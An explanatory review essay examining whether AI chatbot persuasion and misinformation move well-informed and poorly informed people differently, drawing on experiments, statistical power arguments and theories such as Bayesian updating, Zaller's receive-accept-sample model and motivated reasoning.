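# Whether AI persuasion and misinformation affect well-informed and poorly informed people differently

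## The claim, its terms and how it can be tested

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, prefer or do. Most research on it concerns large language models (LLMs), the systems that produce the text in chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a typical study, a chatbot argues for a candidate, a policy or a factual claim, and researchers measure how much people's opinions change. AI persuasion partly overlaps with misinformation, which means false or misleading factual claims, whether or not anyone spreads them on purpose. The overlap is only partial because a chatbot can persuade people with accurate facts, and a false claim can circulate without convincing anyone.

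A common view is that persuasive or misleading AI mainly sways people who know little about a subject, and that it fails or backfires with people who know a lot. Parts of this view appear in both journalism and research. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, Deni Ellis Béchard wrote that when chatbots argued for presidential candidates, people less informed about politics "were the most persuadable". *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) suggests that AI-written search summaries may have the most influence on topics that users know little about.

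The view may also appeal to people for reasons unrelated to evidence. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, surveyed about 300 people in each of the UK and the US. Worry about misinformation was most reliably associated with the belief that other people, especially strangers, are easier to fool than oneself. They also cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Americans were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise fake news. People with these beliefs could easily conclude that the poorly informed are the ones at risk, though the surveys did not test whether they do.

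The common view bundles three claims together:

- The uninformed move more than the informed.
- The informed do not move, or hardly move. This is resistance.
- The informed move the opposite way, away from the position argued for, compared with similar people who met no message. This is backfire.

Invented numbers make it easier to distinguish these claims. Suppose a chatbot argues for a higher minimum wage, and people rate the idea from 0 to 100. If uninformed people move 8 points towards the chatbot's position and informed people move 4, the uninformed move more, but both groups move in the same direction. If nobody moves, the informed are unaffected, but so are the uninformed. If everyone moves 3 points away from the chatbot's position, the argument backfires equally with both groups.

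"It fails or backfires" makes two separate claims, because informed people's average response to one message cannot be both resistance and backfire. The average can also mislead, since it would be zero if half of them moved 5 points towards the chatbot's position and half moved 5 points away, even though everyone moved.

### What "informed" means

Researchers have sorted people by at least seven different characteristics and used the word "informed", or something close to it, for most of them.

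General political knowledge is the number of factual questions about politics that a person answers correctly. *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge* (Barabas, Jerit and colleagues, 2014) describes a widely used set of five questions, which cover which party controls the House of Representatives, what majority overrides a presidential veto, what judicial review is, which party is more conservative, and who the vice president is. A perfect score is weak evidence that someone understands drug pricing or carbon taxes. Topic knowledge is what a person knows about the particular matter under discussion, and the paper treats it as a separate dimension. It draws on the political scientist Martin Gilens, who argued that many people with full marks on general knowledge lack specific facts that would change their views on a policy.

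A retired civics teacher might answer all five survey questions correctly but never have thought about the price of insulin. A neighbour with diabetes might be unable to name the vice president but know to the dollar what insulin costs and which insurance rules apply. When a chatbot argues about drug prices, the neighbour is the informed one, but a survey based on the five questions would classify the teacher as informed and the neighbour as uninformed.

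Researchers often use confidence, which is how sure a person is of an answer whether or not it is right, as a substitute for topic knowledge because it is easy to measure. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) asked people to rate their own familiarity with an economic topic and counted those who reported at least moderate familiarity as having high knowledge. The study chose a topic for each person on which that person disagreed with expert consensus, so that a chatbot could try to correct the mistake. Everyone in the "high knowledge" group therefore held a view that experts reject on the topic they called familiar.

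Education, interest and news use are less accurate measures of how well informed someone is. Education is the strongest single predictor of general political knowledge in the research that Barabas and colleagues review, but their own analysis of more than 300 survey questions found that its influence varies considerably with the kind of fact. Interest leads to knowledge only if people act on it. In a survey of 2,358 US residents, the political scientist Markus Prior found that a preference for news over entertainment predicts political knowledge better when people have more media to choose from. People also report their news use inaccurately. *Evaluation of Media Exposure Items in the 1989 NES Pilot Study* (Price and Zaller, 1990) found that 35% of respondents said they listened to National Public Radio, whereas listening diaries put the weekly audience at 6% of adults. A short test of political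 knowledge predicted who had learned of a major story much better than reported news habits did, even when the story was an airline disaster.

Finally, some researchers ask people how familiar they are with AI. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 299 Americans discuss obscure political topics with chatbots, some of which had a hidden partisan slant. Participants then said whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. Among Democrats, those who claimed to know more shifted less on topics that conservatives tend to support. The other evidence that AI knowledge protects people was weaker, and Fisher and colleagues call the result "hypothesis-generating". Even if the result holds up, it concerns knowledge of AI rather than knowledge of the topic being discussed. Someone who understands how an LLM works may still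 know nothing about covenant marriage, one of the topics in the experiment.

A finding about one of these characteristics can't be assumed to apply to the others. Testing all seven also raises the risk of a false positive. If none made any real difference and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5% threshold would be about 30%.

### Movement and harm

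Uninformed people who change their beliefs more do not necessarily suffer more harm, because the openness that lets a person be misled also lets the person be corrected. Someone who starts out wrong and talks to an accurate chatbot is better off moving 8 points than 4. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM instructed to argue for or against it. The LLM substantially raised belief when it argued for the theory and substantially lowered belief when it argued against it. Costello and colleagues found no consistent truth advantage, meaning that the LLM was not reliably more persuasive when arguing for the true side. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations.

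Ordinary use of chatbots can help in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people who looked up political issues with chatbots learned about as much as people who used search engines. Moving people with sound arguments is also a different kind of influence from tricking them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and calls it manipulation when deception replaces that process. Most experiments use "persuasion" more broadly, for anything that shifts opinion.

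Opinions are also a poor guide to what people do. The experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points, but found no evidence that larger effects on attitudes went with larger effects on behaviour. If that is right, researchers cannot use differences in how much informed and uninformed people change their opinions to measure differences in how they vote or what they sign.

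Harm to a society depends on exposure (who encounters the persuasion), susceptibility (how far it moves them) and consequences (what they then believe and do, and whether that is worse than the alternative). The common view concerns only susceptibility. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that messages differ far more in audience size than in persuasive power, so an audience that moves less could still account for more of the total effect if it encounters more persuasion. Tappin adds in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that whether chatbots do harm depends on what people would have encountered otherwise. A voter who doesn't use a chatbot may see a campaign advertisement instead, and those are often inaccurate.

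### How an experiment can test the claim

A randomized experiment can measure persuasion because chance decides who receives a message. If people chose for themselves, those who talked to political chatbots would differ from the others to begin with, so comparing the two groups would reveal little. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to watch a video unrelated to politics, watch a short video of a human advocate for immigration, or discuss immigration with a chatbot that also argued for it. With enough people, the groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference in opinion comes from what they watched or discussed. The persuasion effect is the average difference in opinion between those who received the message and the comparison group.

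A moderator is a characteristic with which the size of that effect varies. To test whether knowledge is one, researchers measure it before the message, since a chatbot may teach people things, and then calculate the persuasion effect separately for informed and uninformed people. The earlier invented example might look like this:

| Average opinion, 0 to 100 | Comparison group | Chatbot group | Persuasion effect |
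|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Informed | 40 | 44 | 4 |

The test depends on the difference between the two effects, 8 minus 4 points, and not on the informed starting out 10 points lower. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and they call the average effect across everyone, here 6 points, the main effect.

Interactions are much harder to detect than main effects. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose that half of N people are informed, half of each group talks to the chatbot, and individual opinions have a standard deviation of σ. The main effect is estimated by comparing two halves of the sample, and its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is 2σ/√N. The interaction is estimated by comparing four quarters, whose averages are noisier because each has fewer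 people, and its standard error is 4σ/√N, twice as large. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is only a quarter as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably as the main effect takes 4², or 16, times as many people.

The factor of 16 applies only when the gap is half the size of the average effect, such as 7.5 points against 4.5. For 8 against 4, the same formula gives a factor of 9, and detecting a larger gap takes even fewer people. The next table uses Gelman's formula with a standard deviation of 25 points and an average effect of 6. A study needs about 540 people to detect that average effect with 80% power, meaning a four-in-five chance of finding it.

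| Invented pattern | Uninformed | Informed | Gap | People needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The uninformed move somewhat more | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 8,700 |
| The uninformed move twice as far | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4,900 |
| The informed do not move | 12 | 0 | 12 | 540 |
| The informed move the opposite way | 14 | −2 | 16 | 310 |

Stronger versions of the common view are therefore easier to test. A study of ordinary size has a good chance of detecting a gap as wide as those in the last two rows. Testing the milder and more plausible claim, that uninformed people change their views somewhat more, takes thousands of participants. The peer-reviewed guide *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* gives sample sizes for 12 shapes of interaction, grouped by whether the moderator weakens, removes or reverses an effect.

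A study with only 540 people has about a 15% chance of finding a significant difference between the groups if the true pattern is 8 against 4. The margin of error on the gap is more than 8 points either way, so an estimate of 4 would be consistent with the uninformed moving 12 points more than the informed, or with the informed moving 4 points more. Finding no significant difference in such a study is therefore weak evidence that the groups are alike. A significant difference is also suspect, because it may be exaggerated. In Gelman's simulation of a study with 10% power for the interaction, the significant estimates were on average more than three times the true value.

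Testing each group separately, instead of comparing the two effects directly, can also produce false reports of resistance. With the same 540 people, the 8-point effect among the uninformed would be significant about 75% of the time, and the 4-point effect among the informed only about 26% of the time. More than half of such studies would therefore find a significant effect only in the uninformed group, and a careless reader would conclude that knowledge makes people immune. Behavioural scientists at the blog Data Colada list this inference among the reasons so many small studies appear to find interactions.

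Differences between well-informed and poorly informed people are even harder to test when exposure is repeated. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Dynamic Persuasion* that detecting how the effects of several doses of partisan media add up would take an unrealistic number of respondents, even without dividing them into subgroups.

Errors in measuring knowledge also shrink the measured gap in effects between well-informed and poorly informed people. If a short quiz puts one person in five in the wrong group, true effects of 8 and 4 are measured as 7.2 and 4.8, so the gap appears to be 2.4 instead of 4.

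Researchers can randomly assign people to talk to a chatbot, but they can't randomly assign how much people know. Even a large experiment with a good quiz therefore can't show on its own that knowledge makes people harder to persuade. Informed people also tend to differ in age, partisanship and how strongly they hold their attitudes, and any of these could explain why a chatbot moves them less. Statistical adjustment helps only with the traits that researchers measured. Informed people may also have less room to move toward the chatbot's position. Fisher and colleagues found no significant effect of a conservative chatbot on Republicans' views of conservative topics, and they suspect that these people already agreed too strongly to shift much further.

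A correlation between people's knowledge and how much a chatbot changes their views is enough to predict which audience it will persuade more. To find out whether teaching people about the topic would protect them, researchers would have to teach a randomly chosen half of their participants, then randomly choose who in each half talks to the chatbot.

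## What theories of persuasion predict about knowledge

Theories of persuasion give several reasons why knowledge might matter, but they disagree about who is easiest to persuade. Researchers developed most of them decades before chatbots, to explain election campaigns, advertising and laboratory experiments. Their predictions depend on details that the common view leaves out, such as whether people trust the source, whether the message reaches them, and how good the arguments are.

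### Bayesian updating

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that specifies how far a belief should shift when new evidence arrives. Political scientists use it both as a rough description of how people learn and as a standard for judging whether they learn without bias. Gerber and Green (1999), in *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, set out a simple version. A person starts with a best guess and some uncertainty about it. A message then arrives, which the person treats as an imperfect reading of the truth. If both kinds of uncertainty follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best guess shifts by this amount:

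shift = prior variance / (prior variance + message variance) × distance to the message

The prior variance measures how unsure the person was before seeing the message, and the message variance measures how unreliable the person thinks the message is. Each is the square of a standard deviation.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people guess that 30% of small firms would cut jobs after a rise in the minimum wage. A chatbot tells them the figure is 70%, which is 40 points higher, and both treat its claim as having a standard deviation of 20 points. The first person has barely thought about the question, so their guess also has a standard deviation of 20 points. The formula gives a shift of 400 / (400 + 400) × 40 = 20 points, to 50%. The second person has read a good deal about the subject, so their guess has a standard deviation of only 5 points, and the shift is 25 / (25 + 400) × 40,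 or about 2.4 points.

This is the common view's first claim in mathematical form, and it comes close to the second. But the informed person can still be persuaded. Sixteen independent messages of the same kind would move that person 20 points, as far as one message moved the less informed person. A chatbot that rephrases one argument sixteen times hasn't supplied sixteen independent pieces of evidence.

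The prior variance describes how confident people are, which may not match how much they know. Someone who is very sure of a false figure has a small prior variance and will barely change their estimate, even when the chatbot is right. An economist who knows that the studies conflict may be less sure than someone who has read one newspaper column. The formula therefore predicts that people with high quiz scores will change their estimates less only if they are also more certain.

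It also assumes that both people find the message equally reliable. Suppose the chatbot cites a large, careful study. The informed person recognises its quality and gives it a standard deviation of 5, while the uninformed person can't assess it and gives it 40. The informed person now moves 20 points and the uninformed person only 8. Knowledge makes people surer of what they already think, but it can also help them recognise good evidence, and the formula alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

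In this simple model, a message never moves people away from the view it supports. Gerber and Green point out that this is true even when a person finds the evidence unconvincing. They imagine a supervisor who has heard from a dozen co-workers that an employee performs badly, and then hears from one more who thinks the employee is very capable. The supervisor reasonably suspects that the last co-worker is mistaken, but should still think slightly better of the employee.

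The same applies to the two people in the minimum-wage example. After the conversation, the uninformed person thinks there is about an 8% chance that the true figure is 70% or higher. The informed person puts that chance at practically zero and would probably tell a researcher that the chatbot's claim was nonsense. Even so, their estimate has moved 2.4 points towards it. So low ratings for a chatbot's arguments are poor evidence that people resisted them.

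A Bayesian moves away from a message's conclusion only if the message counts as evidence against it. This can happen mainly when the person thinks the source misleads. Suppose someone gives a claim a 50% chance of being true and then hears a chatbot assert it. If they think the chatbot would assert the claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, their belief rises to 80%. If they think the chatbot would assert it equally often either way, as a paid advocate might, the assertion carries no information and their belief stays at 50%. If they think the chatbot is four times as likely to assert the claim when it is false, their belief falls to 20%.

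An expert may draw a milder form of the same inference even when the persuader is honest. The expert may notice that an argument is weak, assume that the persuader would have used a better one if it existed, and become more doubtful. Knowledge of the subject could make this more common, since only someone who knows the good arguments can notice that they are missing.

People who accept the same facts can also move apart in their opinions about policy without being biased. Gerber and Green describe voters who read two studies of capital punishment, one showing that it deters murder and the other that innocent people are sometimes executed. Voters who care most about the murder rate may come to support capital punishment more, and voters horrified by wrongful executions may support it less, although all of them believed both studies. Researchers who measure only policy opinions could mistake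 this difference in values for backfire.

### Receiving and accepting a message

The Bayesian model describes only what happens after a person receives a message. Outside an experiment, many people never receive it, and they are often the people who know least. In 1962 the political scientist Philip Converse discussed a resulting paradox. If arguments and information cause people to switch sides between elections, those who take in the most information should switch most, but people who switched often had less information about politics than people who didn't.

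Converse argued that people who follow politics more closely hear more political messages but are also better at resisting them. According to the summary in *Bringing Converse Back In* (1990), moderately sophisticated voters are sometimes the easiest to persuade because they pay enough attention to hear a campaign's messages but lack the sophistication to resist them. The least informed would be easy to persuade if the messages reached them, and the best informed hear nearly all the messages but reject many of them.

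The psychologist William McGuire argued in the late 1960s that a message has to pass through several steps, including attention, comprehension and yielding, before it changes anyone's mind. Later researchers usually reduce these to reception, which means encountering and understanding the message, and acceptance, which means yielding to it. The same trait can make one of these steps more likely and the other less likely, which may explain why studies so often contradict each other. Fournier, Cutler and colleagues (2005) note in *Who Responds to Election Campaigns?* that psychologists in the 1950s found self-esteem to make people both easier and harder to influence. They report similarly mixed findings on whether news coverage changes the issues on which people judge politicians. Some studies found stronger effects among the less sophisticated, others among the most sophisticated, and one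 found no relationship.

An invented example shows how opinion change can peak among moderately informed people. A person's chance of changing opinion is their chance of receiving the message multiplied by their chance of accepting it once received.

| Invented figures | Least informed | Moderately informed | Best informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of receiving the message | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Chance of accepting it once received | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
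| Chance of changing opinion | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Chance of changing opinion if everyone's chance of receiving it is 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.09 |

In ordinary life, moderately informed people change their minds most often, and inattention partly protects the least informed. The last row differs only in reception. This could happen if an experiment paid everyone to read the same message, or if a chatbot explained each point until the person understood it. The least informed then change their minds most often, followed by the moderately informed.

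The ordering of the groups can therefore differ between a laboratory and an election even if nobody's willingness to accept a message differs. An experiment that requires everyone to talk to a chatbot measures something close to the last row. If most uninformed people would never start such a conversation on their own, the experiment will overstate how much chatbots move them relative to everyone else. (The knowledge-gap hypothesis makes a related point about learning, namely that new information tends to reach better-off groups first.)

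Forced exposure doesn't guarantee reception, though, because reception includes comprehension. If the middle group has a 0.9 chance of receiving the message, the least informed are more likely than that group to be persuaded only if their chance of receiving it exceeds about 0.56. A dense article on monetary policy might not reach that level, even with readers who look at every word. A chatbot that answers questions is more likely to reach it, so the theory gives some reason to expect conversation to remove a barrier that protects uninformed people from printed propaganda but also keeps accurate information from them.

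#### Zaller's version

The best-known version of the theory is the receive-accept-sample model, which the political scientist John Zaller published in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) described the book as mainly a feat of organisation, which joined ideas from Converse, McGuire and others that had been in separate literatures. "Sample" refers to how people answer survey questions. In this model, they draw on whatever considerations come to mind at that moment rather than looking up a fixed opinion. Recent considerations come to mind more easily, so a researcher who asks for an opinion straight after a chatbot conversation may be asking when the chatbot's arguments are easiest to recall.

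Zaller's main addition is an explanation of why informed people resist persuasion. According to his resistance axiom, as reproduced in *John Zaller's RAS Model*, people resist arguments that conflict with their political predispositions, but "only to the extent that they possess the contextual information" needed to notice the conflict. Much of that information comes from cues about who supports what. For example, a conservative who knows that a carbon tax is mainly a left-wing proposal can reject an argument for it without assessing the economics, while one who doesn't know this may accept the argument.

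The model therefore predicts that informed people resist only messages from the other side. When a message suits their predispositions, they are the most likely to hear it and have no reason to reject it. If everyone in the invented example had a 0.9 chance of accepting a welcome message, the chance of changing opinion in ordinary life would be 0.18 for the least informed, 0.54 for the middle group and 0.81 for the best informed.

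Cues also matter for predictions about chatbots, which often argue without a party label. Much of general political knowledge is about which party holds which position, so it should help people resist familiar partisan arguments. It should help much less on obscure topics where the parties have no known positions, such as those in Fisher and colleagues' experiment with slanted chatbots. If nobody can tell which side a message comes from, this model gives little reason to expect informed people to accept it less often than others.

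Fournier and colleagues describe two forms of resistance in Zaller's account of election campaigns. In partisan resistance, people reject unfriendly messages. In inertial resistance, or dilution, a new argument makes little difference because the person already holds so many. Suppose a person has two reasons to support a policy and two to oppose it, and a chatbot adds two more in favour. The share of favourable reasons rises from 50% to 67%. For a person who starts with ten on each side, it rises only to 55%. Dilution leads to much the same prediction as the Bayesian model, and it can occur without any hostility to the message.

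In this model, neither form of resistance can make a single message backfire. The product of two probabilities can't be negative, so the message either moves people towards its position or leaves them where they were. A two-sided campaign can still push informed people further apart, because each group accepts its own side's messages and rejects the other's.

#### How well the model has held up

Zaller (1992), in the chapter *Tests of the one-message model*, argues that opinion change varies predictably with how intense the messages are and whether the issue is familiar. If a message is widespread, even inattentive people receive it. If the issue is also familiar, even they can connect the message with their values. Differences between well-informed and poorly informed people should then shrink, and they should be largest for low-intensity messages about unfamiliar issues.

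Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested these ideas using a survey of 3,609 voters interviewed over the 47 days of the 1988 Canadian election campaign. The parties fought that election over a free trade agreement with the United States. The results supported the reception half of the theory reasonably well. Among the most politically aware third of voters, 65% knew where the parties stood on ties with the US, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But the gap did not grow significantly during the campaign.

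The evidence supported the theory's predictions about acceptance less well than its predictions about reception. Dobrzynska and Blais looked only at voters who knew the parties' positions, which roughly equalises reception. Among those inclined against the agreement, the estimated probability of supporting it fell during the campaign by 0.66 for people with the lowest political awareness and by 0.55 for people with the highest. The least aware therefore brought their opinions into line with their predispositions about as well as the most aware, although the theory predicts that awareness helps people do this. Dobrzynska and Blais suggest that when an issue dominates a campaign, anyone who receives the messages can connect them with their own values.

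The theory is also hard to test because its predictions depend on how intense and familiar the messages are, and researchers have no agreed way to measure either. If a result is unexpected, defenders of the theory can always say the messages were more familiar than they seemed.

In a study of the 2003 Ontario election, Fournier and colleagues surveyed 2,252 eligible voters. They measured reception by how politically informed voters were and acceptance by how ambivalent they were. An ambivalent voter has reasons to favour more than one party. Advertisements, debates, news coverage and polls mostly affected voters who were both well informed and somewhat ambivalent. Poorly informed voters and well-informed voters with one-sided views both hardly responded. This fits the two-step logic but not the common view, since the voters affected were mainly a subset of the well informed.

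Exposure can outweigh resistance. *Exposure to Information, Belief Integration, and Individual Responsiveness to Agenda Change* found that people with more education and more interest in politics responded more to shifts in the media's political agenda between 1964 and 1980. However, this kind of response is easier to produce than a change in someone's position on an issue, and the article calls its attempt to separate exposure from receptivity only suggestive.

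### Thinking about the arguments

In Zaller's model, people react to a message mostly by recognising which side it comes from. Critics object that engaged citizens can also think about what it says. In the 2012 essay, Zaller accepts that they can but doubts that they often do so in politics. His evidence is that the best-informed Americans are the most likely to hold the same combinations of opinions. Among well-informed registered voters in a 2008 survey, 84% of those who favoured higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of those who did not favour higher taxes. The two issues have little logical connection, so these voters seem to be following trusted leaders. Zaller concedes that such data can't rule out the possibility that informed people reason independently from similar values to similar conclusions.

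The elaboration likelihood model, developed by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, treats both kinds of reaction as normal and is meant to predict when each will occur. "Elaboration" means mental effort spent on a message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) explains that people on the central route examine the substance of the arguments and raise questions or objections, while people on the peripheral route pay less attention and rely on cues, such as the speaker's apparent expertise. The theory holds that the central route produces larger and more durable changes. Chaiken (1980) drew a similar distinction between systematic processing and the use of simple rules, and noted that much earlier research had assumed that every influence on persuasion worked through either reception or yielding. The newer theories offer explanations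 of why people yield.

Which route a person takes depends on motivation and ability. Topic knowledge adds to ability, because it is hard to test an argument about drug prices without knowing anything about how insurers pay for drugs. The theory therefore predicts that knowledge makes people more sensitive to the quality of arguments, not that it makes them harder to persuade in general.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot uses strong arguments with some people and weak ones with others, but always sounds equally authoritative. Uninformed people go by the tone and move 5 points toward its position in both cases. Informed people move 8 points after strong arguments and 1 point after weak ones. Even with accurate measurements, a researcher who tested only strong arguments would report that informed people are more persuadable, while one who tested only weak arguments would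 report that knowledge protects people. If the weak arguments were bad enough to provoke mostly objections, informed people might move slightly away from the chatbot's position.

Knowledgeable people may lack the motivation to evaluate an argument carefully. A pharmacist who doesn't care about politics may know a lot about drug prices and still judge a policy argument by its tone. Much of the research concerns people's willingness to think rather than their knowledge. *People have an intuitive understanding of the science of persuasion* (Jarrett, 2010) describes findings that people more inclined to think things through are less swayed by advertisements that use superficial tricks and more persuaded by ones with an intelligent argument. The theory predicts this pattern, but these people may not have known more about the products.

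Researchers commonly sort arguments into strong and weak by asking a separate group of people what they think of them. A strong argument is therefore one that seems good to people who consider it carefully, whether or not it is true. A chatbot that invents a plausible statistic has produced a strong argument in this sense, unless the listener knows enough to recognise the invention. A general habit of careful thought might offer little protection against such an argument, and could make matters worse by leading the person to take a false premise seriously. Specific topic knowledge should help more, provided it covers the fact in question.

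The theory also suggests that chatbots may be persuasive because a conversation invites people to engage with the arguments. Argyle and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 and found that its conversations were not clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

### Motivated reasoning

People sometimes judge evidence by whether it suits what they already believe or the group they belong to, a tendency called motivated reasoning. As Argyle and colleagues summarise it, people have a motive to argue against information that contradicts a strongly held belief, and this can weaken, cancel or reverse the information's effect.

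Knowledge matters in this theory because it supplies counterarguments. For example, two committed opponents of a minimum-wage rise might hear four arguments for it from a chatbot. One knows little about the subject and can think of one objection, while the other knows more and can think of six. If opinion followed the balance of arguments, the first would move towards the chatbot's position and the second away from it. Both are equally motivated to resist, so the difference comes from what they know. Of the theories discussed here, this one comes closest to the common view's third claim.

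*Competence, counterarguing, and attitude change* (1969) proposed part of this mechanism long before researchers applied it to partisan politics. McGuire's theory holds that competence affects attitude change through reception. The paper argued that this is unlikely, and that competence matters instead because more competent people counterargue differently. This would explain resistance even in a laboratory where everyone pays attention. Counterarguing alone doesn't show bias, because a person who refutes a bad argument is reasoning well. Motivated reasoning requires a double standard, in which the person attacks an unwelcome argument but accepts an equally weak one that is welcome.

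Gerber and Green express this double standard mathematically. In their example, voters judge how corrupt a Republican politician is, where 0 is neutral and higher numbers mean more corruption. Republican voters multiply any bad news by a number below 1, then update by Bayes' rule. Suppose that number is 0.5 and a Republican voter currently rates the politician at 10. A report of 40 registers as 20, so the voter's rating rises, but by less than an unbiased person's would. A report of 15 is also worse than the voter's current rating, but it registers as 7.5, so the voter ends up thinking better of the politician. Mildly bad news can therefore backfire. If better-informed partisans are more skilled at explaining bad news away, their multiplier is smaller and more reports will backfire.

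Motivated reasoning is hard to tell apart from ordinary learning because someone with firm beliefs who follows Bayes' rule also finds contrary evidence less convincing. To demonstrate bias, researchers need to compare people who were equally sure beforehand and trusted the source equally. If Democrats and Republicans matched in this way respond differently to the same facts, Bayes' rule can't explain the difference. Few studies make this comparison, and informed and uninformed people are especially hard to match because they usually differ in how sure they are.

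Political scientists have disagreed about how strong the bias is. Gerber and Green found a correlation of 0.77 between yearly changes in presidential approval among Democrats and among Republicans from 1953 to 1988, which suggests that both groups responded to the same events. *Beyond the Running Tally* (Bartels, 2002) also started from a Bayesian model but concluded that party loyalty has a pervasive effect on how people perceive political events. These positions are compatible if partisans discount bad news about their own side without ignoring it. At least some direct tests have not supported the stronger prediction of backfire. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018) found no sign of it in three survey experiments.

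### Telling the theories apart

If an experiment found that informed people changed their views less than uninformed people after talking to a chatbot, the result would fit four theories. It would fit Bayesian updating because the informed people were more certain to begin with. It would fit the receive-accept-sample model because everyone received the message and the informed people recognised that it came from the other side. It would also fit motivated reasoning and, if the arguments were weak, the elaboration likelihood model.

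Researchers can separate these explanations by changing other features of the experiment. If differences in confidence account for the gap, it should disappear among people who were equally confident. If party cues account for it, it should shrink when the message carries no hint of which side it comes from. If argument quality matters, strong arguments should narrow or reverse the gap. If motivated reasoning is responsible, the gap should appear only for unwelcome messages. The receive-accept-sample model makes the same prediction and differs mainly in ruling out backfire.

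The table gives each theory's prediction for a message that conflicts with what people already think. Predictions for the middle group are the least certain, except in the receive-accept-sample model, which gives a specific reason for its prediction.

| Theory | Low knowledge | Middle knowledge | High knowledge | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating, if people who know more are surer and all trust the source equally | Move most | Move less | Move least, but still towards the message | People who were equally sure and equally trusting move by different amounts, or move away |
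| Receive-accept-sample, in ordinary life | Move little, because they miss the message | Move most | Move little, because they reject it | For a quiet message on an unfamiliar issue, the least informed receive it as often as the best informed |
| Receive-accept-sample, if everyone receives the message | Move most | Move less | Move least | The best informed accept a message with clear cues from the other side as often as the least informed |
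| Elaboration likelihood model, if people are motivated to think | Respond to cues, and about equally to strong and weak arguments | Respond somewhat more to strong arguments | Move for strong arguments, and little or slightly away for weak ones | Motivated people who know the topic respond equally to strong and weak arguments |
| Motivated reasoning, if people are attached to their view | Move towards the message | Move less | Move little, or move away | Informed people with strong attachments move as far towards unwelcome messages as uninformed people with equally strong attachments |

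## Experiments on whether knowledge protects against human-made misinformation

In most experiments on misinformation, people read short claims with no supporting argument and judge whether each one is true. Some of these experiments test whether educated or analytical people make fewer mistakes. Others repeat some randomly chosen claims to test whether seeing a claim before makes it more believable. Only the repetition experiments measure how much beliefs change, and in them knowledge has protected people less than most researchers expected.

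### Judging headlines

In the usual task, people see news headlines and mark each one true or false. About half are true, and the false ones come mainly from fact-checking sites such as Snopes. Researchers then calculate discrimination, which is how well a person tells true headlines from false ones, and response bias, which is a tendency to answer "true" or "false" whatever the headline.

Suppose Anna and Ben each judge ten true and ten false headlines. Anna accepts nine of the true ones and four of the false ones, while Ben accepts six of the true ones and one of the false ones. Both get 15 out of 20 right. The standard formula for discrimination is z(share of true headlines accepted) − z(share of false headlines accepted), where z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. Both score about 1.5. They are equally good at telling true headlines from false ones, but Ben is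 more suspicious of all headlines, so he also rejects four true ones. A study that used only false headlines would have made him look much less gullible than Anna.

Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, pooled the raw data from 31 US experiments of this kind, with 11,561 people and 256,337 judgements. On average, people got 68% right and had no overall bias towards answering "true" or "false". The table gives estimates for six characteristics, on a scale where the average person's discrimination is 1.19. "Unclear" means that the 95% interval included zero.

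| Characteristic | Telling true from false | Tendency to answer "true" |
|---|---|---|
| More education | Unclear (0.07) | Slightly higher (0.10) |
| More analytical thinking | Better (0.66) | Lower (−0.19) |
| Older age | Better (0.38) | Lower (−0.19) |
| Republican rather than Democrat | Worse (−0.42) | Slightly higher (0.12) |
| Headline fits the person's politics | Unclear (0.10) | Higher (0.29) |
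| Headline is familiar (six studies only) | Unclear (0.16) | Much higher (1.03) |

The education result gives little support to the common view that informed people are better protected. If "informed" means educated, they were at best slightly better at telling true from false, and they were a little more inclined to believe whatever they read. *Susceptibility to misinformation about COVID-19 around the world* (2020) also found almost no relation between education and belief in false claims about the virus in Ireland, Mexico, Spain, the UK or the US. Training closer to the subject may matter more. *Online Health Misinformation Susceptibility Increases Health Risk Behaviors and Vaccine Hesitancy* (2026) cites research in which nurses with a master's degree or doctorate were less susceptible to health misinformation than other nurses, although people who pursue such degrees also differ in other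 ways.

Sultan and colleagues did not analyse participants' knowledge, either of politics in general or of the topic in the headline. Age may partly reflect knowledge, since older people have had longer to learn, and Sultan and colleagues list this among several possible explanations for the age result. They also caution that older people who take part in online studies may be unusually comfortable with the internet.

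The task has limits as a test of persuasion. Participants have to read every headline and think about whether it is true, which people scrolling through a feed may not do. There is also no comparison group that never saw the headlines, so someone who accepts a false one may already have believed the claim. People who judge a headline correctly may also not act on that judgement. Sultan and colleagues point to earlier research in which older adults shared the most false news, although they are better than younger adults at recognising it. A headline is also fixed, whereas a chatbot can respond to the objections a knowledgeable reader raises.

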